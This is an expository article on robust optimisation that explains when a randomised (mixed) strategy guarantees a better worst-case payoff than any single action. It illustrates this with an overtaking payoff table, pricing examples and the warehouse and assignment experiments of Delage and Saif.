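# Mixed and deterministic strategies for optimising an unknown objective against worst-case parameters

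## The problem: choosing an action when the worst parameter may occur

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation for decisions whose outcome depends on something the decision-maker can neither control nor predict. A parameter with a stated range of values represents this uncertainty, and each decision is judged by its payoff at the worst value in that range. Most work in the field looks for one best decision. A smaller body of work lets the decision-maker choose at random from a probability distribution designed in advance, because in some problems a random choice guarantees a higher average payoff than any fixed one. Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed Strategies for Robust Optimization of Unknown Objectives*, applied this approach to a harder case, in which the decision-maker also does not know the payoffs and has to learn them from a limited number of noisy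 trials.

### A payoff table for overtaking

In one problem that Sessa and colleagues study, an autonomous car travelling at 20 metres per second comes up behind a human-driven car doing 10, and the autonomous car's planner does not know which way the slower car will steer. A small version of this problem has three actions and two steering directions. The illustrative payoffs here are 1 for a clean overtake, 0 for an overtake into the slower car's path, and 0.3 for staying safely behind and losing time.

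| Action | Slower car steers left | Slower car steers right |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake left | 0 | 1 |
| Overtake right | 1 | 0 |
| Brake | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each action x belongs to the set 𝒳 of available actions, here the three rows. The uncertain parameter θ can take any value in the set Θ, here the two columns. The objective f(x, θ) is the payoff of action x when the parameter is θ, so f(overtake left, steers right) = 1.

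A planner who knew θ would overtake on the free side and receive a payoff of 1. A planner who knew only the probability p that the slower car steers left could choose the side that car is less likely to take, since the expected payoff is p for overtaking on the right and 1 − p for overtaking on the left. Choosing by expected payoff is called stochastic optimisation. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) point out in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* that it requires the decision-maker to know or estimate the true probability distribution of the uncertain data. Robust optimisation needs only the set Θ, called the uncertainty set.

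With nothing but Θ to go on, the planner can look along each row for the lowest entry. Overtaking on the left may pay 0, and so may overtaking on the right. Braking pays 0.3 whatever happens. The highest of these row minima is the deterministic maximin value:

τ = max over x in 𝒳 of [ min over θ in Θ of f(x, θ) ] = max(0, 0, 0.3) = 0.3.

Writers often describe the inner minimum as the move of an adversary who sees the action and then chooses the most damaging θ. In a security problem, the adversary may be a real opponent. In driving, it is usually just a way to state a guarantee. The figure of 0.3 holds whether or not the other driver is hostile, or even aware of the car behind.

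The guarantee holds only for parameters in Θ. Gorissen and colleagues list among the field's basic assumptions that the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences only when the actual data lie inside the uncertainty set. If the slower car stops in the middle of the road, an event the table leaves out, the value of 0.3 is no longer guaranteed.

### Origins and uses of the worst-case criterion

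The rule of ranking decisions by their worst outcome goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* dates its appearance in statistical decision theory, then a new field, to the 1940s. A biography of Wald at the University of St Andrews records differing opinions on how far his principle of minimising the maximum risk depended on John von Neumann's 1928 paper, the source of the minimax theorem for two-player games.

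In optimisation itself, Gorissen and colleagues name Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973) as the first published study. Soyster replaced the usual inequalities, which define exactly which solutions are allowed, with a condition on whole sets of possible coefficients. This approach was cautious because it protected against every uncertain coefficient taking its worst value at once. According to *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010), interest surged only in the late 1990s, with new theory by Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski and by Laurent El Ghaoui and co-workers, along with faster computers and better algorithms for convex problems.

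In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) require a solution to satisfy the constraints for all data in a given uncertainty set. Maximising a worst-case payoff can be written in this form by adding a variable t, which the planner maximises subject to f(x, θ) ≥ t for every θ in Θ. In the car table, the largest t that any single row can achieve is 0.3, by braking.

In the diet problem, a textbook example, the goal is to find the cheapest combination of foods that supplies enough of each nutrient. The vitamin C content of an apple varies, so *Parallel Optimization* (2026) lets it take any value in a set of scenarios. The robust diet guards against that variation but costs somewhat more than the diet computed from fixed values. Braking behind the slower car is a similar precaution, except that the planner loses time instead of money.

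Practitioners also use robust models because they can be much easier to solve. Bertsimas and colleagues consider an investor who divides money among ten risky assets and trades off expected return against the probability of a loss. They used 300 past monthly returns to solve the exact probabilistic problem at eight levels of return, which took about 5.2 hours. Solving 600 robust approximations took just under ten minutes. Two of the three kinds of uncertainty set they tried came close to the exact solutions, with the exact method lowering the probability of a loss by at most about 2 to 3 per cent. The third kind tended to give conservative portfolios, so the results depend heavily on the choice of set.

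Gorissen and colleagues list published uses in finance, energy, supply chains, healthcare, engineering, scheduling and marketing, though they also remarked in 2015 that real-life applications were lagging behind the theory. In the basic version of the method, the decision-maker must give each decision variable a specific numerical value before the data become known. The answer is therefore one portfolio, one diet or, for the car, one manoeuvre.

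### One action or a distribution over actions

A deterministic strategy, which game theorists also call a pure strategy, is a single action chosen with certainty. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, from which the decision-maker draws one action when it is time to act. For a finite table, this distribution is a list of probabilities that add up to one, as defined in *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025). For continuous actions, such as steering angles and accelerations, it is a probability measure over the action set, as in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026).

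Once the planner may use a mixed strategy P, the natural quantity to protect is the expected payoff. The randomised maximin value is the highest worst-case expected payoff that any distribution can guarantee:

τ* = max over distributions P on 𝒳 of [ min over θ in Θ of E f(x, θ) ], with x drawn from P.

Suppose the car overtakes on the left or the right with probability ½ each. The expected payoff is ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5 if the slower car steers left, and ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 if it steers right. The worst-case expected payoff is therefore 0.5, whereas committing to either action gives a worst case of 0.

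No other distribution has a better worst case. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of overtaking left, overtaking right and braking. The expected payoff is b + 0.3c if the slower car steers left and a + 0.3c if it steers right. The worst case is the smaller of these, so it is at most their average, (a + b)/2 + 0.3c. Since a + b = 1 − c, this average equals 0.5 − 0.2c, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when c = 0. The two expected payoffs are then b and a, so the worst case is 0.5 only when a = b. Hence τ* = 0.5, compared with τ = 0.3.

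In general, τ* is at least τ, because a planner who may randomise can still choose a single action with probability 1, such as braking every time.

In the formula, the minimum over θ is outside the expectation, so the adversary may know the probabilities but must choose θ without seeing which action the planner has drawn. An adversary who could see the draw first would steer into the overtaking car every time, and the even mixture would then yield 0. The mixture's 0.5 is an average, since any one overtake yields either 0 or 1, whereas braking always yields 0.3.

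### Payoffs that the decision-maker has to learn

So far the planner has had the table to read. In many problems nobody can write the table down, and the decision-maker learns about f only by trying things out. In the formulation of Sessa and colleagues, the learner picks a pair (x_t, θ_t) at each step t and observes

y_t = f(x_t, θ_t) + ξ_t,

where ξ_t is random noise with mean zero, independent from one step to the next. The learner sees one noisy number for the chosen pair and nothing directly about the others. A trial of "overtake left, steers right" might return 0.8 or 1.3 when the true payoff is 1.

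In the driving problem, the unknown objective represents human preferences about driving. Each evaluation simulates the paths of both cars for one action by the autonomous car and one steering angle for the other, then shows the outcome to a user, who scores it. In the published experiments, a formula replaced the user. The grid has 121 actions, each a combination of steering and acceleration, and 11 steering angles for the other car, which makes 1,331 pairs, compared with six in the table.

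Repeating every trial until the noise averages out can take an impractical number of evaluations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes 25 repetitions to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 0.1. That means 150 evaluations for the small table, which may be tolerable, but 33,275 for the full grid, which is more simulated overtakes than any user will wait for. Sessa and colleagues allowed 100 evaluations when they computed a strategy for one starting position of the two cars. So few evaluations can be enough only if a trial at one pair also gives information about similar pairs. The usual tool for this is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every input.

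The formulation also separates two phases. In the learning phase, the learner sets both x and θ. This is easy in a simulator, where the experimenter can make the simulated car steer left and observe the result of an overtake on the left. In the deployment phase, the decision-maker still controls x but not θ. *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues, 2018) gives two other examples. A robot may have many parameters that engineers can tune in development, some of which nobody controls once the robot is at work. A programmer may want one configuration of an algorithm that performs well on several types of data, and can choose the type during testing but not afterwards.

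Control over θ during learning is a substantial assumption. *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* studies a setting without it, in which two players repeatedly play a game with an unknown payoff table. Each player chooses only its own action, and both see the resulting entry, so a learner there cannot choose which column to test. A learner with a simulator can choose the column, and poor payoffs during learning do no harm beyond using up evaluations, because only the strategy reported at the end counts.

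Sessa and colleagues want the learner to use as few evaluations T as possible to find and report a distribution whose worst-case expected payoff is at least τ* − ε, where ε is a tolerance fixed beforehand. In the car table with ε = 0.05, a strategy that never brakes meets this target if it overtakes on the left with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. A strategy that brakes a quarter of the time and divides the rest evenly between the two sides also meets it. Bogunovic and colleagues had set a generally lower target, which is to report a single action whose worst-case payoff is within a tolerance of τ. In the car table, a learner with a small tolerance would meet that target by reporting "brake".

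The remaining questions are why a random draw can guarantee more than any of the actions it draws from, how to find the right distribution when 𝒳 is large and the answer is less obvious than an even split, and how many noisy evaluations it takes to come within ε of τ* when f is unknown. Sessa and colleagues designed their algorithm GP-MRO for the problem in the third question.

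## Why choosing at random can guarantee more than any single action

In the car table, each overtake scores 0 under one value of θ, so a planner who commits to either one can guarantee only 0. If the planner tosses a coin between them, the worst case is the single value of θ that minimises their average score. Neither value blocks both overtakes. A slower car that steers left, for example, blocks the left-hand overtake but leaves the right-hand one clear. Each column of the table therefore averages a 0 and a 1, which guarantees the planner an expected score of 1/2.

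The same argument works for any mixed strategy P:

min over θ of E f(x, θ) ≥ E [ min over θ of f(x, θ) ], with x drawn from P.

The right-hand side is the average of the actions' worst payoffs, with the worst parameter chosen separately for each action. The left-hand side is the worst value of the average payoff, with a single parameter applied to all the actions. The inequality holds because each action's payoff is at least its own minimum at every θ, so the average payoff is at least the average of the minima. For the even mixture of the two overtakes, the left-hand side is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.

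The two sides are equal when one parameter is worst for every action in the mixture. For example, steering left is the worst case for overtaking on the left, and braking does no better there than anywhere else, so mixing these two actions cannot guarantee more than the 0.3 that braking guarantees alone.

This inequality compares a mixture only with the average guarantee of the actions it mixes, so a mixture can still guarantee less than the best single action. For example, overtaking on the left with probability 0.9 and on the right with probability 0.1 guarantees 0.1, which is more than either overtake guarantees alone but less than braking guarantees. But the best mixture never guarantees less than the best single action (τ* ≥ τ), because the planner can still choose that action every time.

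### Actions that each succeed under one parameter

Kawase and Sumita (2018), in *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization*, give a small example in which choosing at random guarantees strictly more than any single choice. The decision-maker may pick item a, item b or nothing, and the adversary picks one of two objective functions. One function equals 1 if a is picked and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for b. Any single choice scores 0 under at least one function, so τ = 0. Picking a or b with probability ½ each gives an expected score of ½ under both. This is in effect the car table with a brake worth nothing.

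The example extends to n actions and n parameters, with n at least 2, where action i has payoff 1 at parameter i and 0 at every other parameter. A guard who can watch only one of n gates, without knowing which one an intruder will use, faces these payoffs. Each action has payoff 0 at some parameter, so τ = 0. A mixed strategy with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has expected payoff p_j at parameter j, so its worst case is the smallest of the probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the smallest is at most 1/n, and it equals 1/n when they are all equal, so τ* = 1/n.

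Since τ is 0 here, the ratio τ*/τ is not finite. Adding a safe action whose payoff is a small δ at every parameter, with 0 < δ < 1/n, makes it finite. Then τ = δ, while τ* is still 1/n, so the ratio is 1/(nδ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks. With two gates and δ = 0.001, the mixture guarantees 500 times as much as the best single action. Sessa and colleagues rely on this when they write that τ* can be arbitrarily larger than τ. Even when the ratio is large, the guaranteed payoff can be small. With 100 gates, the best mixture guarantees only 0.01.

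Kawase and Sumita also prove a general bound of this kind for payoffs that are never negative. Suppose there are m parameters, and let v_j be the highest payoff that any action achieves at parameter j. If v is the smallest of these m numbers, then

v/m ≤ τ* ≤ v.

The lower bound comes from taking the best action for each of the m parameters and choosing one of these actions at random, with equal probability. The chosen action is then best for the true parameter with probability at least 1/m. The upper bound holds because no strategy can earn more than v_j at parameter j. In the car table, v = 1 and m = 2, so τ* lies between 0.5 and 1, and its true value is 0.5. With the 11 steering angles of the larger driving problem, the lower bound would be only v/11, which may be far below what a better mixture achieves.

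### The minimax theorem and the adversary's side

The proof that no mixture in the car table guarantees more than 0.5 averaged the two columns with equal weights. The argument works with any weights, and one can read them as a mixed strategy for the adversary. Let Q be any probability distribution over the parameters. The worst-case payoff of a mixed strategy P is at most its payoff averaged over Q. That average is in turn at most what the best response to Q would earn:

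min over θ of E f(x, θ) ≤ E f(x, θ) with x from P and θ from Q ≤ max over x of E f(x, θ) with θ from Q.

So every Q gives an upper limit on τ*. Suppose Q puts probability ½ on each steering direction. Overtaking on either side then has an expected payoff of 0.5, and braking has 0.3. The best response earns 0.5, so τ* is at most 0.5, which is exactly what the even mixture of overtakes guarantees. A different Q would give a looser limit. If the slower car steers left with probability 0.7, overtaking on the right earns 0.7, so the limit is only 0.7.

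Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a tight limit of this kind exists whenever there are finitely many actions and finitely many parameters:

max over P of [ min over Q of E f(x, θ) ] = min over Q of [ max over P of E f(x, θ) ].

The theorem applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players must be allowed to randomise, and the expected payoff must be linear in P for fixed Q and linear in Q for fixed P, which is always true for finite tables. The equality often fails if neither player may randomise. In the car table, a planner who must choose a single action first can guarantee only 0.3, but if the adversary must name a single steering direction first, the planner can get 1. When both may randomise, the value is 0.5.

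Irving Glicksberg later showed that the equality also holds for mixed strategies over infinite sets, provided the sets are compact, such as closed and bounded intervals, and the payoff is continuous. This includes the setting of Sessa and colleagues, which has a compact set of actions and finitely many parameters, as long as f is continuous. The equality can fail if the payoff jumps. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe constructed a game where this happens, in which both players choose numbers between 0 and 1.

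An optimal Q also limits which actions can be in an optimal mixture. No action earns more than τ* against such a Q, but an optimal P earns τ* on average. Every action in the support of P must therefore earn exactly τ*, because an action that earned less would bring the average below τ*. In the car table, braking earns 0.3 against the even Q, which is less than τ*, so no optimal mixture includes braking.

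Q is needed only for the proof. The other driver does not have to toss a coin, as long as θ does not depend on the action drawn.

### How many actions a mixture needs

For a finite table, finding the best mixture is a linear programme, that is, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Write p_i for the probability of action x_i, and t for the guaranteed payoff:

maximise t
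subject to Σ_i p_i f(x_i, θ_j) ≥ t for each parameter θ_j,
Σ_i p_i = 1, and p_i ≥ 0 for every i.

If the car overtakes left with probability a, overtakes right with probability b and brakes with probability c, the constraints are b + 0.3c ≥ t, a + 0.3c ≥ t and a + b + c = 1.

Some optimal mixture uses at most m actions, where m is the number of inequalities in this programme. Subtracting a slack variable, which measures how far the expected payoff at the corresponding parameter exceeds t, turns each inequality into an equation. The probabilities must also add up to 1, which makes m + 1 equations. We can assume t is positive, because adding the same constant to every payoff does not change which mixtures are best. If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where there are no more non-zero variables than equations. One of the non-zero variables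 is t, so at most m probabilities are non-zero.

In the car table, m = 2, and the optimal mixture uses two of the three actions. In the larger driving problem, with 121 actions and 11 steering angles, some optimal mixture uses at most 11 of the actions. Kawase and Sumita apply the same result to mixtures that an iterative algorithm builds from many actions. They solve a linear programme to reduce each mixture to no more actions than there are objective functions, without weakening the guarantee.

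When there are infinitely many parameters, m doesn't limit how many actions an optimal mixture needs, but *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (Guan and Mišić, 2023) proves a related limit. It applies when there are finitely many actions and the parameter is a list of M numbers from a compact set that is also convex (it contains every point between any two of its members). If the payoff is convex in the parameter, some optimal mixture uses at most M + 1 actions. Guan and Mišić apply this to a shop that sets prices for several products without knowing exactly how demand responds. For 11 products the limit is 133 price lists, but an optimal mixture they computed from grocery data on orange juice needed only six.

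### When randomising gains nothing

Suppose that braking guarantees a payoff of 0.6 instead of 0.3. Averaging the two columns as before shows that a mixture that brakes with probability c has a worst-case payoff of at most (1 − c)/2 + 0.6c. This bound is largest at c = 1, so the planner should always brake, and τ* = τ = 0.6.

If braking yields a reward s between 0 and 1, then τ = s and τ* = max(0.5, s). Randomising helps only when s is below 0.5, and the gain is then 0.5 − s.

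The threshold is visible on a graph where each action is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs under the two steering directions. The overtakes are at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and mixing them gives the points on the straight line between them, which passes through (0.5, 0.5). Braking at (0.3, 0.3) lies below that line, so a mixture of overtakes beats it under both steering directions. If braking were at (0.6, 0.6) instead, it would lie above the line, and no mixture of overtakes would match it under both directions.

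Guan and Mišić give an exact condition for finitely many actions, adapting a result from earlier work on choosing product assortments. Randomising gains nothing if and only if some distribution Q over the parameters gives every action an expected payoff of at most τ. When braking has a payoff of 0.6, the even Q meets this condition, with expected payoffs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. When braking has a payoff of 0.3, no Q meets it, because under any Q at least one of the overtakes has an expected payoff of at least 0.5.

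#### Saddle points

The condition is easy to check when Q can put all its probability on a single parameter. This happens when there is a saddle point in pure strategies, meaning an action x* and a parameter θ* such that x* is the best action at θ* and θ* is the worst parameter for x*. If Q puts probability 1 on θ*, no action achieves more than τ, so τ* = τ.

Roadworks on the right-hand side of the road would create a saddle point in the original car table. Overtaking on the right would score 0 in both columns, so both ways to overtake would fail if the slower car steered left. Braking would then be the best action against steering left, and no other parameter would make braking score lower. The planner could therefore guarantee 0.3 and no more, even by choosing at random.

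A saddle point is sufficient but not necessary for randomising to gain nothing. With braking at 0.6 and no roadworks, for example, there is no saddle point, because whichever way the slower car steers, an overtake on the other side yields 1. Randomising still gains nothing, so a planner who looked only for saddle points would wrongly expect a mixture to help.

Guan and Mišić use a classical theorem on games to show that a saddle point always exists when the actions and the parameters both form compact convex sets, and the payoff is continuous, quasi-concave in the action and quasi-convex in the parameter. For a single price, quasi-concave means that as the price increases, revenue never rises again once it has started to fall. Pricing one product whose demand falls exponentially with its price meets these conditions. Pricing several such products together generally does not, because a sum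 of single-peaked revenue curves can have several peaks.

#### Concave payoffs and the mean action

Randomising also gains nothing when the decision-maker can replace a mixture by its average. Suppose that 𝒳 is a convex set, so that any average of available actions is itself available, and that f(x, θ) is concave in x for every θ. Jensen's inequality then states that

E f(x, θ) ≤ f(E x, θ) for every θ.

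The single action E x, the mean of the mixture, does at least as well as the mixture at every parameter. It therefore does at least as well in the worst case, so τ* = τ. Guan and Mišić, who give this proof, point out that it holds for any set of parameters and that f need not be well-behaved in θ. For example, the return on a portfolio is linear in the amounts invested, so an investor who puts half the money in each of two funds gets, in every state of the market, the same return as the average from choosing one fund by coin toss.

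Guan and Mišić give a pricing example in which the decision-maker cannot choose the average. A firm sells one product and does not know which of two demand curves is correct. At price p it sells either 10 − p units or 4 − 0.2p units.

| Price | Revenue if demand is 10 − p | Revenue if demand is 4 − 0.2p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 15 |
| 7.5 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |

If the firm may charge only 5 or 10, the best single price is 5, which guarantees revenue of 15. Charging 5 with probability ⅔ and 10 with probability ⅓ gives an expected revenue of about 16.67 under either demand curve, so it guarantees more. If the firm may charge any price from 5 to 10, randomising no longer helps, because both revenue curves are concave and the set of prices is convex. Charging the mixture's mean price, about 6.67, guarantees about 17.78, and charging 7.5 guarantees 18.75, the most that any strategy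 can. No mixture of 5 and 10 can therefore guarantee more than 18.75, which is an instance of a more general bound on the gain from randomising.

With a continuous range of actions, a mixture can guarantee more than any single action even when just one of the possible payoff functions is not concave. In another of Guan and Mišić's examples, the price p can be anything from 1 to 4, and the revenue is either p(10 − 2p), which is concave, or 10/p, which is convex. The best single price, about 1.14, guarantees about 8.79. Charging 1 with probability 17/21 and 2.5 with probability 4/21 guarantees about 8.86, a gain of less than one per cent.

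The overtaking problem is far from concave. Steering angles form an interval, so the planner can choose the average of steering left and steering right, but this means driving straight into the back of the slower car. The planner therefore cannot get the benefit of randomising between left and right by taking their average.

### How to test a given problem

These results suggest two questions to ask before computing anything. The first is whether the decision-maker can blend actions without losing payoff. If payoffs are concave and choices are divisible, they can, and a single action is enough. If payoffs are not concave, or choices come in whole units (one gate, one price from a short list), the second question is whether the good actions fail at different parameters. If they all fail at the same one, as the overtakes do next to the roadworks, a mixture of them fails there too.

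A yes to the second question does not prove that randomising helps, as the table with braking at 0.6 shows. When there are finitely many parameters, an exact test uses only those at which the best single action's payoff falls to τ. Randomising helps exactly when some mixture of actions has an expected payoff above τ at all of them.

Suppose such a mixture exists, and the decision-maker uses it with a small probability and the best single action otherwise. The expected payoff then rises above τ at the listed parameters. At the other parameters, the single action already gives more than τ, so the expected payoff stays above τ if the probability of using the mixture is small enough. Conversely, if τ* exceeds τ, the expected payoff of an optimal mixture is above τ at every parameter, including the listed ones.

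In the original car table, braking has a payoff of 0.3 in both columns, so both columns are on the list. The even mixture of overtakes has an expected payoff of 0.5 in each. If braking has a payoff of 0.6 instead, both columns are still on the list, but the expected payoffs of any mixture of overtakes add up to 1 across the two columns, so they cannot both exceed 0.6.

The test is easiest when the list has only one parameter, because any action that does better at that parameter is enough. Guan and Mišić prove this case for finite sets of prices. They expect most robust pricing problems to benefit from randomising, since the best robust price is rarely the best price for its own worst case. But the benefit may be small. Suppose that braking scores 0.6 if the slower car steers left and 0.61 if it steers right. Steering left is now the only worst parameter for braking, and overtaking on the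 right scores 1 there, so randomising must help. The best mixture brakes about 99 per cent of the time and overtakes on the right otherwise, which raises the guarantee from 0.6 to about 0.604.

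## How large the gain from randomising is

In the pricing example with two possible demand curves, letting the firm charge any price between 5 and 10 raised its guaranteed revenue by 3.75. The gain from randomising between the two prices could not exceed that figure, and was about 1.67. *The Value of Randomized Solutions in Mixed-Integer Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Delage and Saif, 2018) proved a general bound of this form for problems in which some decisions must be whole numbers, and measured the gain in three such problems.

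### The gap to the relaxed problem

In these problems an action x is a list of n numbers, some of which must be integers. For example, a 1 could mean opening a warehouse at a site and a 0 leaving the site empty. The adversary picks a probability distribution over the uncertain quantities from a given set of distributions, called the ambiguity set. In the earlier framework, θ is the distribution the adversary picks and h(x, θ) is the expected cost of action x under it.

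Delage and Saif work with costs, so the decision-maker minimises and the adversary maximises. Let v_d be the lowest worst-case cost of any single action, and v_r the lowest worst-case expected cost of any mixed strategy. If payoffs are costs with the sign reversed, τ = −v_d and τ* = −v_r, and the value of randomisation is v_d − v_r.

A convex relaxation replaces the set of actions 𝒳 with a larger convex set 𝒳′ that contains every action and every weighted average of actions. The smallest such set is the convex hull of 𝒳. In the warehouse problem, a relaxation allows the planner to open half a warehouse. Let v_c be the lowest worst-case cost in 𝒳′. If h is convex in x for every θ, then

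v_c ≤ v_r ≤ v_d, and therefore v_d − v_r ≤ v_d − v_c.

The mean E x of any mixed strategy P is a weighted average of actions, so it belongs to 𝒳′, even if it is not a feasible action itself (half a warehouse, for example). By Jensen's inequality, the mean's cost is no higher than the mixture's expected cost at any θ, so its worst-case cost is no higher either. This holds for every mixture, so v_c is a lower bound on v_r.

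The bound also holds when the decision-maker minimises a convex risk measure instead of expected cost. A risk measure turns a random cost into a single number, and it is convex if the risk of a weighted average of two random costs is never more than the same weighted average of their risks. For this case, Delage and Saif rely on an earlier result by Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann that randomising gains nothing when the available random costs form a convex set.

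The bound is tight (v_r = v_c) if three further conditions hold: the criterion is expected cost, h is affine in x (linear plus a constant), and 𝒳′ is the convex hull of 𝒳. Jensen's inequality then becomes an equality, so a mixture has the same expected cost as its mean at every θ. Every point of the convex hull is the mean of some mixture, so some mixture matches the optimal point. In the pricing example, revenue is a curved function of price, which is why the gain from randomising is less than half of the 3.75 that the bound allows.

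The car table meets all three conditions if the planner writes each manoeuvre as three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen manoeuvre and 0 for the others. The convex hull is then the set of mixed strategies, which are all triples of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the relaxed problem has the value 0.5. This saves no variables, because the planner still needs one for each action. The theorem is more useful when a few variables can describe a huge number of actions. For example, 225 variables describe all of the about 1.3 trillion ways to match 15 workers with 15 jobs.

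The number of variables also limits how many actions a mixture needs. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in n dimensions is a weighted average of at most n + 1 points of that set. In the plane, for example, any point in the hull lies in a triangle with corners in the set. Under the conditions for a tight bound, the decision-maker can solve the relaxed problem, write its solution as an average of at most n + 1 actions, and use the weights as probabilities. The resulting mixture has the same expected cost as the relaxed solution at every θ, so it is optimal.

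If the expected cost is convex in x but not affine, the limit of n + 1 may not hold. Delage and Saif show that a finite mixture is still enough, and that it needs at most one action for each possible setting of the integer variables.

### A warehouse in one of two towns

Delage and Saif illustrate the gain with a company that serves two towns. Opening a warehouse costs f (which here is not the payoff function), and moving one unit of goods between the towns costs c. The company knows only that total demand will not exceed d. Its costs at the two extremes are as follows.

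| Decision | All demand in town 1 | All demand in town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open in town 1 | f | f + cd |
| Open in town 2 | f + cd | f |
| Open in both | 2f | 2f |

When f is greater than cd, the best single decision is to open one warehouse, with a worst-case cost of f + cd. If a company chooses the town by coin toss, it pays f for the warehouse, and each unit of demand has an even chance of needing transport. For demands θ₁ and θ₂, the expected cost is f + c(θ₁ + θ₂)/2, which is at most f + cd/2.

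The relaxed problem has the same value, a worst-case cost of f + cd/2. Half a warehouse in each town costs f in total, and each half serves half of the demand in both towns, so the company carries half of all goods from one town to the other.

Randomising gives the largest percentage cut when f = cd, where the saving of cd/2 lowers the worst-case cost by 25 per cent, from 2f to 1.5f. If f is four times cd, the cut is only 10 per cent because the set-up cost makes up most of the total. The cut also shrinks when f is below cd, because opening both warehouses is then the best single decision. At f = cd/2, opening both costs the same as the coin toss does on average, so randomising gains nothing. Opening both plays the same role here as braking does in the car table.

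### Limits on the ratio

When the decision-maker maximises a payoff, the ratio τ*/τ can grow without limit, as the example of the guard and the gates showed. But for linear costs that are never negative, Delage and Saif report an unpublished result by Dimitris Bertsimas, Ebrahim Nasrabadi and James Orlin that v_d is at most n + 1 times v_r.

Some optimal mixture uses at most n + 1 actions, so one of them has a probability of at least 1/(n + 1). If costs are never negative, the mixture's expected cost at that action's worst parameter is at least 1/(n + 1) of the action's worst-case cost, because the other actions cannot offset it. This argument does not carry over to payoffs, because an action that earns nothing at some parameter does not stop the rest of the mixture from earning something there.

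A similar limit applies to regret, which is the cost of a solution minus the cost of the best solution for the same data. Mastin, Jaillet and Chin (2015) bounded how much randomising can reduce the worst-case regret. When the data are one of k scenarios, the best single solution has a worst-case regret at most k times that of the best mixture. The mixture's expected regrets across the scenarios add up to at most k times its worst one, so some solution in the mixture has regrets with a sum no larger than that. Regret is never negative, so none of that solution's regrets exceeds the sum. When each cost instead lies in its own interval and a solution's cost is the sum over its chosen items, the factor is 2. The proof uses the solution that is cheapest when every cost is at its midpoint. Suppose the adversary chooses with equal probability between that solution's worst data and the mirror image,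 in which each cost moves to the opposite end of its interval. Every solution's expected cost is then its midpoint cost, so no solution or mixture has a lower expected regret than the midpoint solution, whose expected regret is at least half its worst.

### Assignment and facility location

Delage and Saif tested randomisation on computer-generated instances of three problems. In the assignment problem, the planner matches demand points one-to-one with supply points, and each possible pair has an uncertain cost. In the other two, the planner chooses where to open facilities before knowing customers' demand. Only one of these two limits how much a facility can supply.

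The planner in these tests has ten past observations of the uncertain quantities. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of these data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. In the assignment problem, with a radius of 150, an adversary can add a total of 150 to the expected costs, summed over all pairs.

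Delage and Saif published the work in the *INFORMS Journal on Computing* in 2022. The figures below come from the 2018 working paper and its April 2019 revision, which has larger instances. The gain is the percentage cut in worst-case expected cost compared with the best single plan.

| Problem and size | Version | Instances | Radius | Average gain at that radius | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
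| Assignment, 15 × 15 | 2018 | 20 | 150 | 27.1% | 31.1% |
| Assignment, 100 × 100 | 2019 | 10 | 1,200 | 44.48% | 47.14% |
| Facilities without capacity limits, 100 sites | 2018 | 20 | 550 | 1.47% | at most 2.5% |
| Facilities without capacity limits, 300 sites | 2019 | 10 | 1,600 | 1.37% | at most 1.87% |
| Facilities with capacity limits, 15 sites | 2018 | 20 | 70 | 1.99% | 4.29% |

In all three problems, the gain disappears at both ends of the range of radii. At r = 0, the planner knows the distribution, and no mixture can have a lower expected cost than its best plan. At a very large r, the adversary can push every uncertain quantity to its upper limit at once, which is the worst case for every plan. The problem then has a saddle point, so randomising gains nothing.

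A simplified assignment problem shows what happens in between. Suppose all 225 pairs in a 15 × 15 problem each cost 15, and the adversary can raise each cost by up to 10, with the increases totalling at most r. A single plan uses 15 pairs and costs 225 before the adversary acts. With r = 150, the adversary can raise all 15 of those costs by the full 10, which brings the total to 375.

The planner can instead choose with equal probability among 15 plans that together use every pair exactly once. Each pair is then used with probability 1/15, so raising costs by 150 in total adds 10 to the expected cost. The result is 235, which is 37 per cent less than with a single plan. At r = 2,250, the adversary can raise all 225 costs to the limit, and the expected cost is 375 with or without randomising. The gain is therefore greatest when the adversary has just enough to raise every cost in one plan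 to the limit. For a 100 × 100 problem with r = 1,000, the same calculation gives 2,500 for a single plan and 1,510 for the mixture, a cut of almost 40 per cent.

Delage and Saif explain their results the same way. A single plan depends on only n of the n² costs in the table, whereas a mixture can spread its exposure over all of them. They expect large gains in other problems where each solution uses a small share of the uncertain items, such as the shortest path and travelling salesman problems, but did not test these.

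Facility location lacks this feature. The planner has to serve every customer, so an increase in demand at one site raises the cost of every plan that has no facility there. The adversary's best move against one plan is therefore also good against most of the others, which limits the gain from randomising. The relaxation also points to a small gain. When facilities have no capacity limits, its solution often consists of whole numbers or values close to them, so the gap between v_c and v_d is small. In the 100-site instances, the bound alone showed that randomising could gain less than 3 per cent. Computing the bound took 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 10.6 seconds for the optimal mixture.

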